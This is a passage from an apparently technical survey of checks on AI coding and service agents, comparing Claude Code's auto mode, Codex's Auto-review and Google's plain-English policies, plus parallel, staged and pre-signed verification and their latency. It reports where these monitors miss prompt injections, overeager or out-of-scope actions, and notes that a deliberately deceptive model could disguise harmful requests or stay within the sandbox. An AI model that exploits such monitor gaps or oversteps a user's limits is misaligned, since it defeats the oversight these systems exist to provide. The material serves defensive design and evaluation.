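| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the test could barely measure what auto mode adds. It is better evidence that Codex's safeguards help, since attacks succeeded less than a third as often with Auto-review as with full access. But full access also turns off Codex's sandbox, so the sandbox may account for some of the difference. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

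Auto mode became the default for Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. By November 12, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Codex's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

Codex reviews only actions that would take the agent outside its *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without network access. To do anything else, such as download a file from the internet, the agent has to request permission. *Auto-review* sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

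Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. Across the internal deployment, the agent recovered from more than half of the refusals.

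The reviewer receives more context than Claude Code's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. The reviewer does not receive the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up with read-only commands, so it could check who owns job "abc123", but it rarely uses them. This broader access also exposes the reviewer to text written by the agent or an attacker, which Anthropic's design avoids.

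OpenAI published these results in April 2026:

| Measure | Result | Source of the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated actions approved | 99.1% | Internal sessions from March 2026 |
| All actions approved, including those in the sandbox | 99.93% | Internal deployment |
| Overeager actions refused | 90.3% | Synthetic cases |
| Prompt injection attacks refused | 99.3% | Synthetic cases |
| Harmful runs with at least one refusal | 96.1% | Hard cases from a benchmark called MonitoringBench |

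OpenAI measured the 99.1% approval rate on actions that users had approved. Users approve almost everything, so some of the 0.9% that the reviewer refused may have deserved refusal, and that figure should not be read as a false positive rate. A reviewer that approved every request would score 100%, so the approval rate is useful only alongside the safety results.

The 99.3% covers only attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. Most of the missed cases got through because the reviewer rated them as not serious enough to block, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed. The MonitoringBench result counts a run as caught if the reviewer would refuse at least one action in it, which is easier than refusing every harmful one. Codex's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions can't be compared directly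 with auto mode's 17%, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones.

Codex also tells the agent not to seek the same result by another route after a refusal. It interrupts the agent after three consecutive refusals, or ten in the last 50 reviews, within a single turn. A user can approve one retry of exactly the same action. The reviewer still checks the retry, with a note that the user approved it, and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

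Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and in their own tests they found cases in which the reviewer could be misled. They add that it can't be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act entirely within the sandbox.

### Google's rules in plain English

Google's *semantic governance policies* are for companies that run their own agents. An administrator writes rules in ordinary English, and a language model applies them to each proposed tool call. In Google Cloud's example, a rule forbids automatically processing refunds above $75. If a customer asks for a refund on an $89 order, the policy engine should reject the agent's call to process it.

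The check takes place between the agent and its model:

1. The model's response, including any proposed tool calls, passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway sends the proposed calls, the rules and the conversation history to the policy engine.
3. The engine checks whether each call matches the user's request and complies with the rules. A call has to pass both tests.
4. If a call fails, the engine replaces it with a denial message before the response reaches the agent.

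The agent must receive each model response in one piece. Many applications *stream* responses, passing on the text as the model generates it, but Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* specifies that the engine doesn't support this. The engine presumably can't remove a call until it has received all of it. A streamed response may produce an error or no verdict at all, so a company should check that verdicts appear in its logs.

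A company can start in "dry run" mode, which is the same as shadow mode. It can also turn off the comparison with the user's request and enforce only its own rules, although Google warns that this weakens protection against hostile instructions in emails or documents.

Rules in plain English are most useful for requirements that are hard to program. For a fixed limit such as $75, an exact rule like those AWS offers avoids the risk that a model will misapply the limit. Google's documentation for its plain-English policies gives no error rates, so a company would have to measure them in dry run mode.

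Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list the policies as a public preview from June 29, 2026. Google added support for other companies' models in October, but as of November 23, the notes did not list the policies as generally available.

### What the three systems choose to check

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Google's policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | Shell commands, web requests and most other calls with outside effects | Requests to leave the sandbox and other calls that need approval | Every tool call in a supported model response |
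| Exempt | Read-only tools, project edits and calls matching narrow allow rules | Actions permitted in the sandbox | No category of tool call |
| Tool results shown to the reviewer | No | Yes, where relevant | Not specified; the reviewer gets the chat history |
| Main standard | The user's intent and a list of dangerous actions | The user's intent, a security policy and the likely harm | The user's intent and the company's own rules |

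Anthropic exempts project edits from review because they are usually reversible, and OpenAI exempts sandboxed actions because the sandbox limits the damage. Google has no comparable boundary, since even a routine call by a refund agent may move money, so a model must evaluate every proposed call. A sample log entry for one refund lists 1,859 tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

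An exemption also means that the classifier's miss rate understates that of the whole system. If a share *e* of harmful actions bypasses the classifier, and the classifier misses a share *m* of the rest, the system misses

*e* + (1 − *e*)*m*.

In the test by Ji and colleagues, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it reviewed, but the system as a whole missed 81.0% of all harmful actions. This implies that about 36% of them bypassed the classifier.

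A reviewer also can't always tell from a command what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a common command for rebuilding a program. Depending on the instructions in the project's Makefile, it can delete temporary files or the source code. Claude Code's classifier can take those instructions into account if the agent wrote them during the session. If they were already there, the classifier receives the same command whichever files it will delete. Codex's reviewer could open the Makefile and check, provided it recognizes the need.

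### Requests that leave the limits unstated

The 81.0% in Ji and colleagues' test is far above Anthropic's 17%, but the two figures come from very different work. Ji and colleagues chose tasks with a clear user goal but unclear limits.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same 128 tasks to measure how much those missing limits matter. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The request doesn't mention ownership, but the benchmark's answer permits deleting only the user's own files. The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, another coding agent with an automatic reviewer. In their setup, Codex's reviewer also had to approve state-changing commands inside the sandbox.

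In the original runs, Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the actions that exceeded the limits, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. The reviewers also blocked 37%, 31% and 10% of permitted actions, respectively. None blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

The high miss rates mostly measure how readily the reviewers assume permission when the request is vague. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result. A careful person with the same information could not have known the rule either, but might have asked. Anthropic also instructs its classifier to treat the agent's unapproved choices as unauthorized.

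Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to each request and had the same reviewers judge the same actions again. The "before" figures come from new verdicts on the original requests, so some differ from the live-run figures.

| | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
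| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, but switching to a stronger model did not. With the original requests, a stronger model missed 82 of Codex's 84 forbidden actions, while the default model missed 77. On Claude Code's 24 forbidden actions, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the reasoning stage and the software treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

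Some of the remaining errors come from how the reviewers are designed. Codex's reviewer rates the user's authorization and the action's risk. In one round with the limits stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions low on authorization and medium on risk, but approved 16 of them. Nearly all of its explanations for those 16 approvals described the action as reversible or limited in scale.

The results also bear on Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results. Yang and colleagues ran a common review procedure with nine models on forbidden job cancellations. Each cancellation identified the job only by its number. The models missed 60% of these cancellations when they were given the limits but no tool results, and 4% when they were given tool results. Withholding tool results may protect a classifier from hostile text, but it can also prevent it from applying a rule it has been given.

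Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits in the request, none proposed a forbidden action in any of the 384 runs. But these limits were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the benchmark's answers, whereas a user would have to think of them in advance.

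## Checking in parallel and delaying only the commitment

With a parallel check, the agent does not have to wait for each verdict, but the check prevents harm only if the software can still discard or reverse an action's effects when a refusal arrives.

### The two settings in OpenAI's Agents SDK

The Agents SDK is OpenAI's kit for building agents. It lets a developer attach an "input guardrail", a check on the user's first message. A shop could use one to spot messages that try to trick the agent into a fraudulent refund. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a page in the kit's documentation, describes two settings:

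- In parallel mode, which is the default, the check and the agent start together. If the check fails, the kit raises an error and halts the run, but the agent may already have used tools.
- In blocking mode, the check finishes before the kit calls the agent's model. If it fails, no tool has run.

Suppose the check takes two seconds, and the agent needs 1.5 seconds to look up an order and refund it. In parallel mode, nothing holds the refund until the check finishes, so the error arrives half a second after the money has gone. Unlike in shadow mode, the error stops the agent from doing anything else, but it doesn't reverse the refund.

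OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends parallel mode when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work, and blocking mode when starting the agent is too costly or risky. Parallel mode is probably fine for an agent whose first few steps only read harmless data. If the agent can pay refunds straight away, the developer should also follow the guide's advice to put a check next to the tool that causes the effect. The kit's "tool guardrails" run before each call and can reject it, so a shop could check the customer's message in parallel and still hold every refund until its own check passes.

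Tool guardrails cover only functions the developer has defined. The kit's built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and patching files don't use these guardrails. For shell commands, the guide suggests an approval pause, in which the kit saves the state of the run and resumes it once someone has approved or rejected the command.

### An early design that withheld the effects

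Operating-systems researchers had a way to run ahead safely by 2008. Speck, which Nightingale, Peek and colleagues, in *Parallelizing Security Checks on Commodity Hardware*, describe, lets a program continue while security checks, such as a virus scan, run on other processor cores. What Speck does with an unchecked effect depends on the effect:

- If the program changes a file or influences another program, the operating system keeps an undo log and can roll the change back.
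- If the program sends something to the screen or the network, the system holds the output until the checks pass.
- If the system can do neither, the program waits.

A check for leaks of sensitive data ran 7.5 times as fast in parallel on an eight-core computer. Virus scanning ran about three times as fast. The speedup is possible because most of what a program does is internal, and the system has to delay only the part that others could observe.

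### Staged, compensated or neither

The same distinction applies to an agent's actions. Software can *stage* an effect by keeping it private until the verdict arrives, or *compensate* for it by taking a second action that reverses the first, but some effects can't be handled either way.

| | Examples | While the check runs | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | File edits in a private copy, an open database transaction, a pending refund | Nobody outside can see the effect | The software discards it |
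| Compensated | A paid refund, a hotel booking | The effect is real and visible | The software tries to reverse it, perhaps for a fee |
| Neither | A sent email, a disclosed secret | The effect must not happen yet | Nothing can undo it |

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer between agents and their tools that runs reversible actions immediately and delays irreversible ones. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the three bookings immediately because it can cancel them, but it queues the email and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails or a check rejects the trip, Atomix cancels any bookings it has made and discards the email.

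The researchers tested several methods on 500 emails that should never have been sent. The tasks failed for five reasons, including a veto by a check.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Send, then compensate | 400 of 500 |
| Restore a checkpoint and retry | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix, holding the email | 0 of 500 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 of 500 |

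Every method delivered all 500 legitimate emails in a matching test. Two other methods that held the email back also made no mistakes, so the benefit comes from the delay rather than from the rest of Atomix. The bottom row shows how much depends on the developer classifying each tool's effects correctly.

An agent can keep working while its email is held for checking, as long as it doesn't need a reply. An action needs a blocking controller, which makes the agent wait, when its effect is irreversible and the agent's next step depends on the result. For example, an agent might send a customer's address to an outside service to check whether it is valid. The request discloses the address, and the agent can't get the answer without sending it. The same applies to an instant bank transfer that returns a receipt the agent needs for its next step.

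Whether an action can be reversed also depends on the service that carries it out. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added a delay to its API, which made the same request reversible for 48 hours.

Compensation is weaker than staging because other people can act on an effect before it is reversed. If a shop tries to reverse a refund it has already paid, the customer may have closed the account or spent the money. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, makes a similar point about payments and messages. It also reports that only 27 of the 435 works it covers have any rollback mechanism, so a developer can't assume that an agent framework includes one.

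### Checking the staged result

Staging can also give the verifier better evidence. If an agent's "cleanup.sh" script runs on a private copy of the files, the verifier can count the deletions before any original file is deleted. Staging runs the script instead of simulating it as Sentinel does, so unexpected effects on the copied files show up too.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to whole tasks. It keeps file changes in a private copy, puts messages and other outside effects in an outbox, and records which results the agent used to produce later ones. At the end of the task, it checks everything together, then either makes the changes and releases the outbox or discards them both.

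Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains an API key, summarizes the log and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on duty. Reading the log and sending the message are both necessary, but information derived from the key may reach the channel, and a check on any single call could easily miss it. Cordon can trace the path from the log through the summary to the message, even if the key no longer appears word for word.

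In a test on 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped all 45 before any harmful effect became final. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as checks on single tool calls and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five too late. The researchers designed both the workflows and the stand-ins, so the result shows that Cordon handles the risks they had in mind, but not that it would catch everything in real use. With Cordon, the agent's success on two benchmarks of ordinary tasks stayed within normal variation.

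Checking a whole task keeps its changes from taking effect until the end, and other people may edit the original files or records in the meantime. Staged work therefore needs another check when it is committed. In database experiments by Zheng and colleagues, re-evaluating an action's safety conditions as part of the write took a median of only 0.19 milliseconds.

### Continuing a workflow during verification

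Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, use parallel checks to catch wrong answers. Their system, Sherlock, runs workflows in which several language-model steps pass results to one another. It works in three stages:

1. It chooses which steps to verify. The researchers deliberately introduced faults into more than 100 workflows and found that errors in the final step did the most damage, followed by errors in the first. Among the middle steps, those that combine many inputs were the most vulnerable.
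2. It chooses a verifier for each of these steps, such as a stronger model that revises the answer or a vote among several answers. A small trained model makes this choice by weighing the expected gain in accuracy against the cost.
3. It starts the next steps while the verifier works. If the verifier changes the answer substantially, Sherlock discards the steps that used the old answer and runs them again with the new one.

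Sherlock's verifiers improved accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with no verification. Running ahead instead of waiting for each verifier saves time, and the table shows the average reduction.

| Benchmark | Time until all steps have run | Time until the answer is verified |
|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection (following instructions) | 51.4% | 21.9% |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62.9% | 48.7% |

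A user who only wants to read a draft gets the saving in the middle column. If the answer leads to a payment, the software has to wait for verification, so the saving is the one in the right-hand column. At the 99th percentile of latency on the mathematics benchmark, that saving was only 5.5%.

Sherlock's rollback discards text and repeats steps, which wouldn't retract an email that one of those steps had sent. Sherlock also verifies only the most vulnerable steps, which is a sensible way to improve answers with limited resources but a poor way to prevent harm, because a harmful action can occur at any step.

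### Running tool calls in an isolated copy

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, go further and start tool calls before the agent has requested them. Coding agents often wait minutes for a test suite to finish. During that time, a small model predicts the agent's next call, and TomasuLLM runs it in a *copy-on-write overlay*. The overlay shares the original files and makes a private copy of a file only when the call changes it. TomasuLLM uses the result only if it passes four checks:

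1. The agent has now requested exactly this call.
2. Everything the call read is still current.
3. The recorded output is complete and in the expected form.
4. The changes the call made can still be applied to the real files.

For example, TomasuLLM may run a syntax check early, and the agent may then edit the file. When TomasuLLM detects that the file has changed, it discards the result and runs the syntax check again.

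TomasuLLM made agents 1.31 times as fast on 100 short programming tasks and 1.35 times as fast on 28 command-line tasks. On 18 very long tasks, agents were on average 1.27 times as fast when compared at the same points of progress. Agents solved 41.7% of the short tasks with or without it. The researchers audited 4,010 validation records and found no case in which TomasuLLM accepted a result it should have rejected. It also caught all 20 hidden dependencies that they planted.

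The four checks don't test whether an action is harmful, so an agent's request to delete every file in a folder can pass them all and go ahead. A developer could add a safety verifier at the same point, where it would have a record of every file the command had changed. TomasuLLM doesn't run calls early if they are irreversible or if it can't trace their dependencies. It also waits for the agent to write its own edits, since a predicted edit would contain invented text.

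### Checks with a firm deadline

In some systems, an effect becomes final at a particular moment, and a parallel check only has to finish before then. One example is Aptos, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger whose completed transactions nobody can reverse. Aptos checks the code of its programs, which are written in a language called Move, when it loads. Further checks during execution catch violations that the first check missed, such as a forged access permission.

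*Defense-in-Depth Runtime Safety in Move* (Gao, Grieskamp and colleagues, 2026) explains how Aptos can execute a transaction without some of these later checks and record the route it took through the code. Once the result is settled in memory, an idle processor thread replays the route with the checks on. If it finds a violation, the system aborts the whole batch of transactions before writing anything to the ledger.

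With 16 to 32 threads, checking in parallel reduced the throughput lost to the checks from about 15–16% to 10–11%. With fewer than eight threads, it was slower than checking during execution because few threads were idle. Parallel checks need spare capacity, and on a busy machine they take processor time from the work they are supposed to speed up.

Aborting a whole batch is reasonable for Aptos because a violation should occur only when someone exploits a bug in the earlier check. It would work badly with a typical agent verifier. If a verifier has an independent 2% chance of flagging each harmless action, a batch of 100 harmless actions has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. An agent system should therefore discard only the rejected action and whatever depends on it.

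A check on a robot's next movement has to finish before the movement starts, because a collision can't be undone. *SAVE-WAM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals with robots whose model plans a long series of movements while earlier ones are still under way. This saves time, but the plan may be out of date by the time the robot carries it out. SAVE-WAM divides the plan into short segments. While the robot performs one segment, the software uses a recent camera image to check quickly whether the next one still fits the scene. If it doesn't, the software discards the rest of the plan and the model makes a new one.

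| | Success, simulation | Success, moving a cube to a plate | Time, moving a cube to a plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only after each series ends | 92.80% | 90% | 44.1 s |
| Plan ahead without checks | 82.76% | 40% | 23.9 s |
| Plan ahead with SAVE-WAM | 92.76% | 90% | 28.5 s |

The simulation figures are averages over 50 tasks, and the other two columns come from a real robot. SAVE-WAM reversed nearly all of the drop in success rate caused by planning ahead, while keeping most of the time saved. It doesn't need to undo actions because each check finishes before the segment it covers begins. In effect, it is a blocking controller that does its work while the robot is already busy.

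An agent could use the same approach when it has already planned several steps, such as a series of refunds from a list. The verifier could check the second refund while the payment service processes the first. This doesn't work when each action depends on the previous result, because the next proposal doesn't exist yet. SAVE-WAM checks only whether a movement still suits the task, so detecting dangerous movements would require a separate check.

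### What a late refusal costs

The most obvious cost is wasted work. Ro and colleagues estimate it from the *match rate*, the probability *m* that the verifier agrees with a step's output. If *N* is the set of later steps that run before the verdict, the expected waste is

(1 − *m*) × Σ<sub>j∈N</sub> (cost of running step *j* + cost of verifying step *j*).

Suppose the verifier takes six seconds and agrees 80% of the time. Each later step takes 2.5 seconds, so the agent can finish two while it waits. If each step costs two cents to run and one cent to verify, a refusal wastes six cents, and the expected waste is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 cents. A slower verifier lets the agent run further ahead, which increases the waste after a refusal.

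With the safety verifier from the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the software would discard work after about 3% of actions, mostly because of false alarms.

Predicting the agent's next call also adds computation. TomasuLLM used only 42% of its predicted calls, and it needed about 2.1 seconds of extra computing time for each second it saved the user.

Sherlock can also fail to roll back when it should. To avoid needless repetition, it keeps the later steps if the verifier's answer is similar enough to the original. For instruction-following and tool-use tasks, it measures similarity by the longest sequence of words that the two answers share in the same order. "The customer is owed a refund of $90" and "The customer is owed a refund of $900" share seven of their eight words, so they score 0.875. With a threshold of 0.8, Sherlock would keep the steps based on the wrong amount. In Sherlock's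 tests, such measures were no better than chance for code and mathematics, so it always rolls back fully for those tasks. A shop should also roll back fully whenever an answer contains an amount, an account number or a name.

Compensation is itself an action and may fail. Mohammadi and colleagues ran customer-service tasks in which each call had a 30% chance of an injected fault, far more than most real systems would face. Atomix finished 57% of the tasks cleanly, whereas the version that relied on compensation alone finished at most 7%. Restoring a checkpoint and retrying finished 53%, about as well as Atomix, but the same method had sent 200 unwanted emails in the other test. Even Atomix can't guarantee that two held emails go out together. If the first is sent and the second keeps failing, it can only record what happened.

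The hardest problem to control is that the agent may build later steps on one that is then rejected. While a refund is pending, the agent may draft a reply, add a note to the customer's account and start a return. If the verifier rejects the refund, the software has to find and discard all of these. It also has to correct the agent's record of the conversation, which still contains a message that the refund is pending. Otherwise the agent may tell the customer that her money is on its way.

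A verdict can also depend on an earlier action that is still being checked. Suppose refunds are limited to $500 per order, and the agent proposes a $300 refund and then a $250 refund on the same order before the first verdict arrives. If the verifier counts the pending $300, it rejects the second refund, which turns out to be unnecessary if the first is cancelled. If it ignores the pending $300, it may allow both, and the customer receives $550.

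The remedy is to settle verdicts in order. TomasuLLM makes results final only in the order in which the agent requested the calls. Atomix makes an action final only when no earlier work on the same resource is outstanding. Under a rule like Atomix's, the $250 refund would have to wait for the verdict on the $300 refund, but refunds on other orders could go ahead.

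## How much time checking adds

In the refund example, the blocking controller delayed a legitimate $90 payment by 0.8 seconds and the parallel check by 0.5 seconds. Shadow mode added no delay. The delay over a whole session can be calculated the same way, as long as the verifier is free when each action arrives and every verdict is "allow".

### The delay in each arrangement

Let *q* be the share of actions that the software checks and *v* the time a check takes. Under a blocking controller, each checked action waits for *v* and the others don't wait, so the average delay per action is

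*q* · *v*.

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) applies the same formula to a system that reuses stored answers but verifies doubtful matches first. The verifier is a small model and adds about 9 to 19 milliseconds per request.

Some verifiers have two stages, like Anthropic's auto mode, where a slow reasoning stage runs only if a fast stage flags the action. If the stages take *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub>, and the fast stage passes on a share *s*, the average check takes

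*v* = *v*<sub>1</sub> + *s* · *v*<sub>2</sub>.

In a parallel check, other work goes on while the verifier runs. If that work takes *w*, a checked action is delayed only by the remainder,

max(0, *v* − *w*).

The verifier took 0.8 seconds to check the $90 refund. Creating the pending refund took 0.3 seconds of that time, so the check added 0.5 seconds. If the verifier rejects an action, designs that roll back also need time to undo and repeat work.

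An asynchronous shadow verifier works on a copy of the action, so it adds no delay, though it uses as much computation as a blocking verifier. With a synchronous shadow verifier, the software waits for the verdict before it continues, so the delay is again *q* · *v*, even though the verdict changes nothing. A synchronous trial is still useful because it lets users experience the delay of enforcement before any action is refused.

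### A session of 100 actions

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and the software checks 30 of them. The fast stage takes 0.5 seconds per action, and the reasoning stage takes another 5 seconds for each action the fast stage flags. These times are invented, but the share flagged, 8.5%, comes from Anthropic's test of auto mode, in which the fast stage flagged 8.5% of harmless calls. The average check then takes 0.5 + 0.085 × 5 = 0.925 seconds, so 30 checks take about 28 seconds. Using only the reasoning stage for all 30 would take 150 seconds.

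| | Two-stage check | Reasoning on every checked action |
|---|---|---|
| Delay when blocking, or in synchronous shadow mode | 28 s | 150 s |
| Delay in parallel, with 2 s of other work per check | 9 s | 90 s |
| Delay in asynchronous shadow mode | 0 s | 0 s |
| Verifier time used in each arrangement | 28 s | 150 s |

The GPT-5.5 agent that Chen and colleagues timed took 3.75 seconds per step, so 100 actions would take a little over six minutes. The two-stage check would lengthen that session by about 7% and constant reasoning by 40%.

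Two stages are faster than reasoning about everything only if *s* is less than 1 − *v*<sub>1</sub>/*v*<sub>2</sub>. In the example, the limit is 90%, which leaves a wide margin. But a first stage that is slower than the second can never save time. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) reports such a case. A local model with a median time of about 2 seconds passed its "block" verdicts to GPT-4o-mini, which needed about 1 second by itself. About 60% of calls reached the second stage, partly because half of the test calls were malicious. The pair took 2.8 to 3.0 seconds, but it raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4o-mini alone.

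The saving is much larger when the first stage is ordinary code. In *Agent-Sentry*, a call to the model judge takes 1.2 seconds on average, and a recorded session contains about two actions that need a decision. Sending every one to the judge would add about 2.4 seconds per session. Only 3.1% of decisions reach the judge, so it adds about 0.07 seconds per session on average, and the deterministic checks add less than 0.01 seconds.

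### The overhead of intercepting a call

Even a verifier that answers instantly causes some delay, because the software has to intercept the call, copy the relevant fields and record the decision. Ferrando measured this delay for AgenticRV on a laptop-class processor. A one-step agent program took 0.22 milliseconds to run without AgenticRV. Connecting it to AgenticRV added 0.70 milliseconds, and a first verifier added another 0.41, for a total of 1.33. In a separate test, a single tool call took 0.30 milliseconds with no verifiers, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight.

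The verifiers in this test returned an answer without checking anything, so the figures leave out the verifier's own computation, which is usually most of *v*, as well as network trips and competition from other requests. The percentages are not informative either. AgenticRV made the one-step program six times as slow only because that program did almost nothing.

In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) timed Oathpost, a rule-based verifier that runs as a separate service and writes each decision to a database before it responds. Applying the same policy took different amounts of time depending on where the software intercepted the call.

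| Interception point | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper inside the agent's program | 39.5 ms | 68.1 ms |
| Hook in a coding agent | 43.9 ms | 72.5 ms |
| Proxy on the network path | 54.7 ms | 90.8 ms |
| Gateway in front of a tool server | 91.8 ms | 139.9 ms |

Calls that the gateway refused took almost as long as calls it permitted (89.3 milliseconds against 95.3), so forwarding the call to the tool accounts for little of the delay. Shaw ran everything on one laptop with a development version, and a tuned system might well be faster. Even the longest of these times is short compared with most checks by a language model.

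### Model-based checks in running agents

In the comparison of compiled rules with a model judge on airline tasks, the judge made simulations take 74% longer. Several other measurements from 2026 come from agents working on benchmark tasks, where the verifier holds each call until it decides. These measurements vary widely, mostly because the verifiers run at different points and write answers of different lengths.

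*StepGuard* (2026) describes a small guard model that inspects every tool call. Each check took 0.60 seconds, so at 4.22 calls per task, checking took 2.53 seconds, or 7% of the total task time. Chen and colleagues' execute-ask-refuse verifier took 1.57 seconds per step, or 42% of the agent's own time. A general safety classifier took 0.15 seconds on the same hardware, but it output only "safe" or "unsafe", while the verifier also gave a reason and, where needed, a question for the user.

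A judge model can spend most of its time writing its answer. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, limiting one judge to 10 tokens of output instead of 50 cut its median time from 1.98 to 0.30 seconds, while the share of malicious calls it caught barely changed, from 96.5% to 96.3%. A developer who only needs an allow-or-block verdict can save a lot of time by not asking for an explanation, but the agent then gets no specific reason for a refusal.

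PolicyGuard, the judge built by Kang and colleagues, is slow, but it checks only state-changing calls, so it runs fewer than two checks per task. The table compares airline tasks with and without PolicyGuard. In the first three rows, the agent and the verifier use the same model.

| Agent and verifier | Checks per task | Median time per check | Average task without verifier | Average task with verifier |
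|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.27 | 7.9 s | 32.4 s | 45.3 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.30 | 11.3 s | 38.7 s | 57.7 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.58 | 19.2 s | 67.5 s | 112.3 s |
| GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4-mini as verifier | 1.08 | 2.6 s | 32.4 s | 32.8 s |

With Gemini, 1.58 checks at a median of 19.2 seconds each come to about 30 seconds, but tasks became 45 seconds longer. Part of the difference is the extra conversation after a refusal, which *q* · *v* leaves out. The median also covers only checks that passed, and a few very slow checks would raise the average without raising the median. The smaller verifier's results show how much the choice of model matters. The 0.4-second difference in its row is too small to be reliable, though, because the simulated customer's replies also vary in length.

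In some designs, most of the delay comes from refusals. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a system that returns feedback to the agent, which then revises its plan and resubmits it. The average time per step rose from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds. The system added up to 24 seconds, and the longest delays typically occurred when the context was long and the agent had used all its permitted attempts.

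PolicyGuide, the later system by Kang and colleagues, runs before every reply to the customer. Tasks took 5.5 to 5.8 times as long with it as with the agent alone. Some companies may accept the extra time for telecom tasks, where PolicyGuide helped most, but it would be hard to justify for airline and retail tasks.

None of these figures comes from production traffic. Auto mode does run in production, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says only that it may have "a small impact" on the latency of tool calls.

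### Approvals signed in advance

If the software already knows an action before it is due, the verifier can check it during the wait. Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, splits the check into an early review and a short final check:

1. The application fixes the complete request. For a file upload, this includes the destination and the exact contents.
2. A review service applies the policy and signs a pass. The pass covers only this request, works once and expires after five minutes.
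3. When the request is due, trusted software rebuilds it from the data it is about to send and computes a fingerprint.
4. A gate verifies the signature, the expiry time and the fingerprint, and checks that nobody has used the pass. In a single database transaction, it marks the pass as used, updates any quota and stores a receipt.
5. The software sends the request.

If someone changes the file after the review, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gate blocks the upload. Copying a pass doesn't allow extra uploads. When eight processes tried to use the same pass at once, the gate let only one through.

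Wang tested the design with 4,800 small writes to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, 2,400 in each of two modes. In synchronous mode, a worker picked up a write before requesting its review. In prepared mode, the review service signed passes for a batch of 160 writes before any worker started sending those writes. Both modes used the same review service and the same gate. All 4,800 writes succeeded.

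The study measured two durations. The *boundary* time runs from when a worker picks up the write until the gate permits it. The *lifecycle* runs from the start of the review until the software has verified the stored file. The table gives the average lifecycle and the p95 boundary time, which is the time within which 95% of cases finish.

| Workers | Boundary p95, synchronous | Boundary p95, prepared | Average lifecycle, synchronous | Average lifecycle, prepared |
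|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 ms | 11.4 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45.4 ms | 10.3 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334.0 ms | 9.8 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

Preparing the passes made the last step much shorter, but the whole process took longer at every level. Wang's breakdown of one prepared write shows why. The review took 7.1 milliseconds, the gate 6.9, the upload 103.0 and the final verification 16.3. The other 1,161.9 milliseconds were mostly spent waiting for the service to review the rest of the batch and for a worker to become free.

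Prepared mode runs the review earlier but does not make it faster. With one worker, the median boundary time was 14.5 milliseconds in synchronous mode and 7.1 in prepared mode, a difference of about the length of one review. The gap is much wider with 32 workers because requests compete for the review service, and in prepared mode that competition takes place before the boundary clock starts.

Moving the review helps if the wait would have happened anyway. Let *L* be the time between fixing the request and needing to send it, *v* the review time and *g* the gate's time. The delay when the request is due is then

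*g* + max(0, *v* − *L*).

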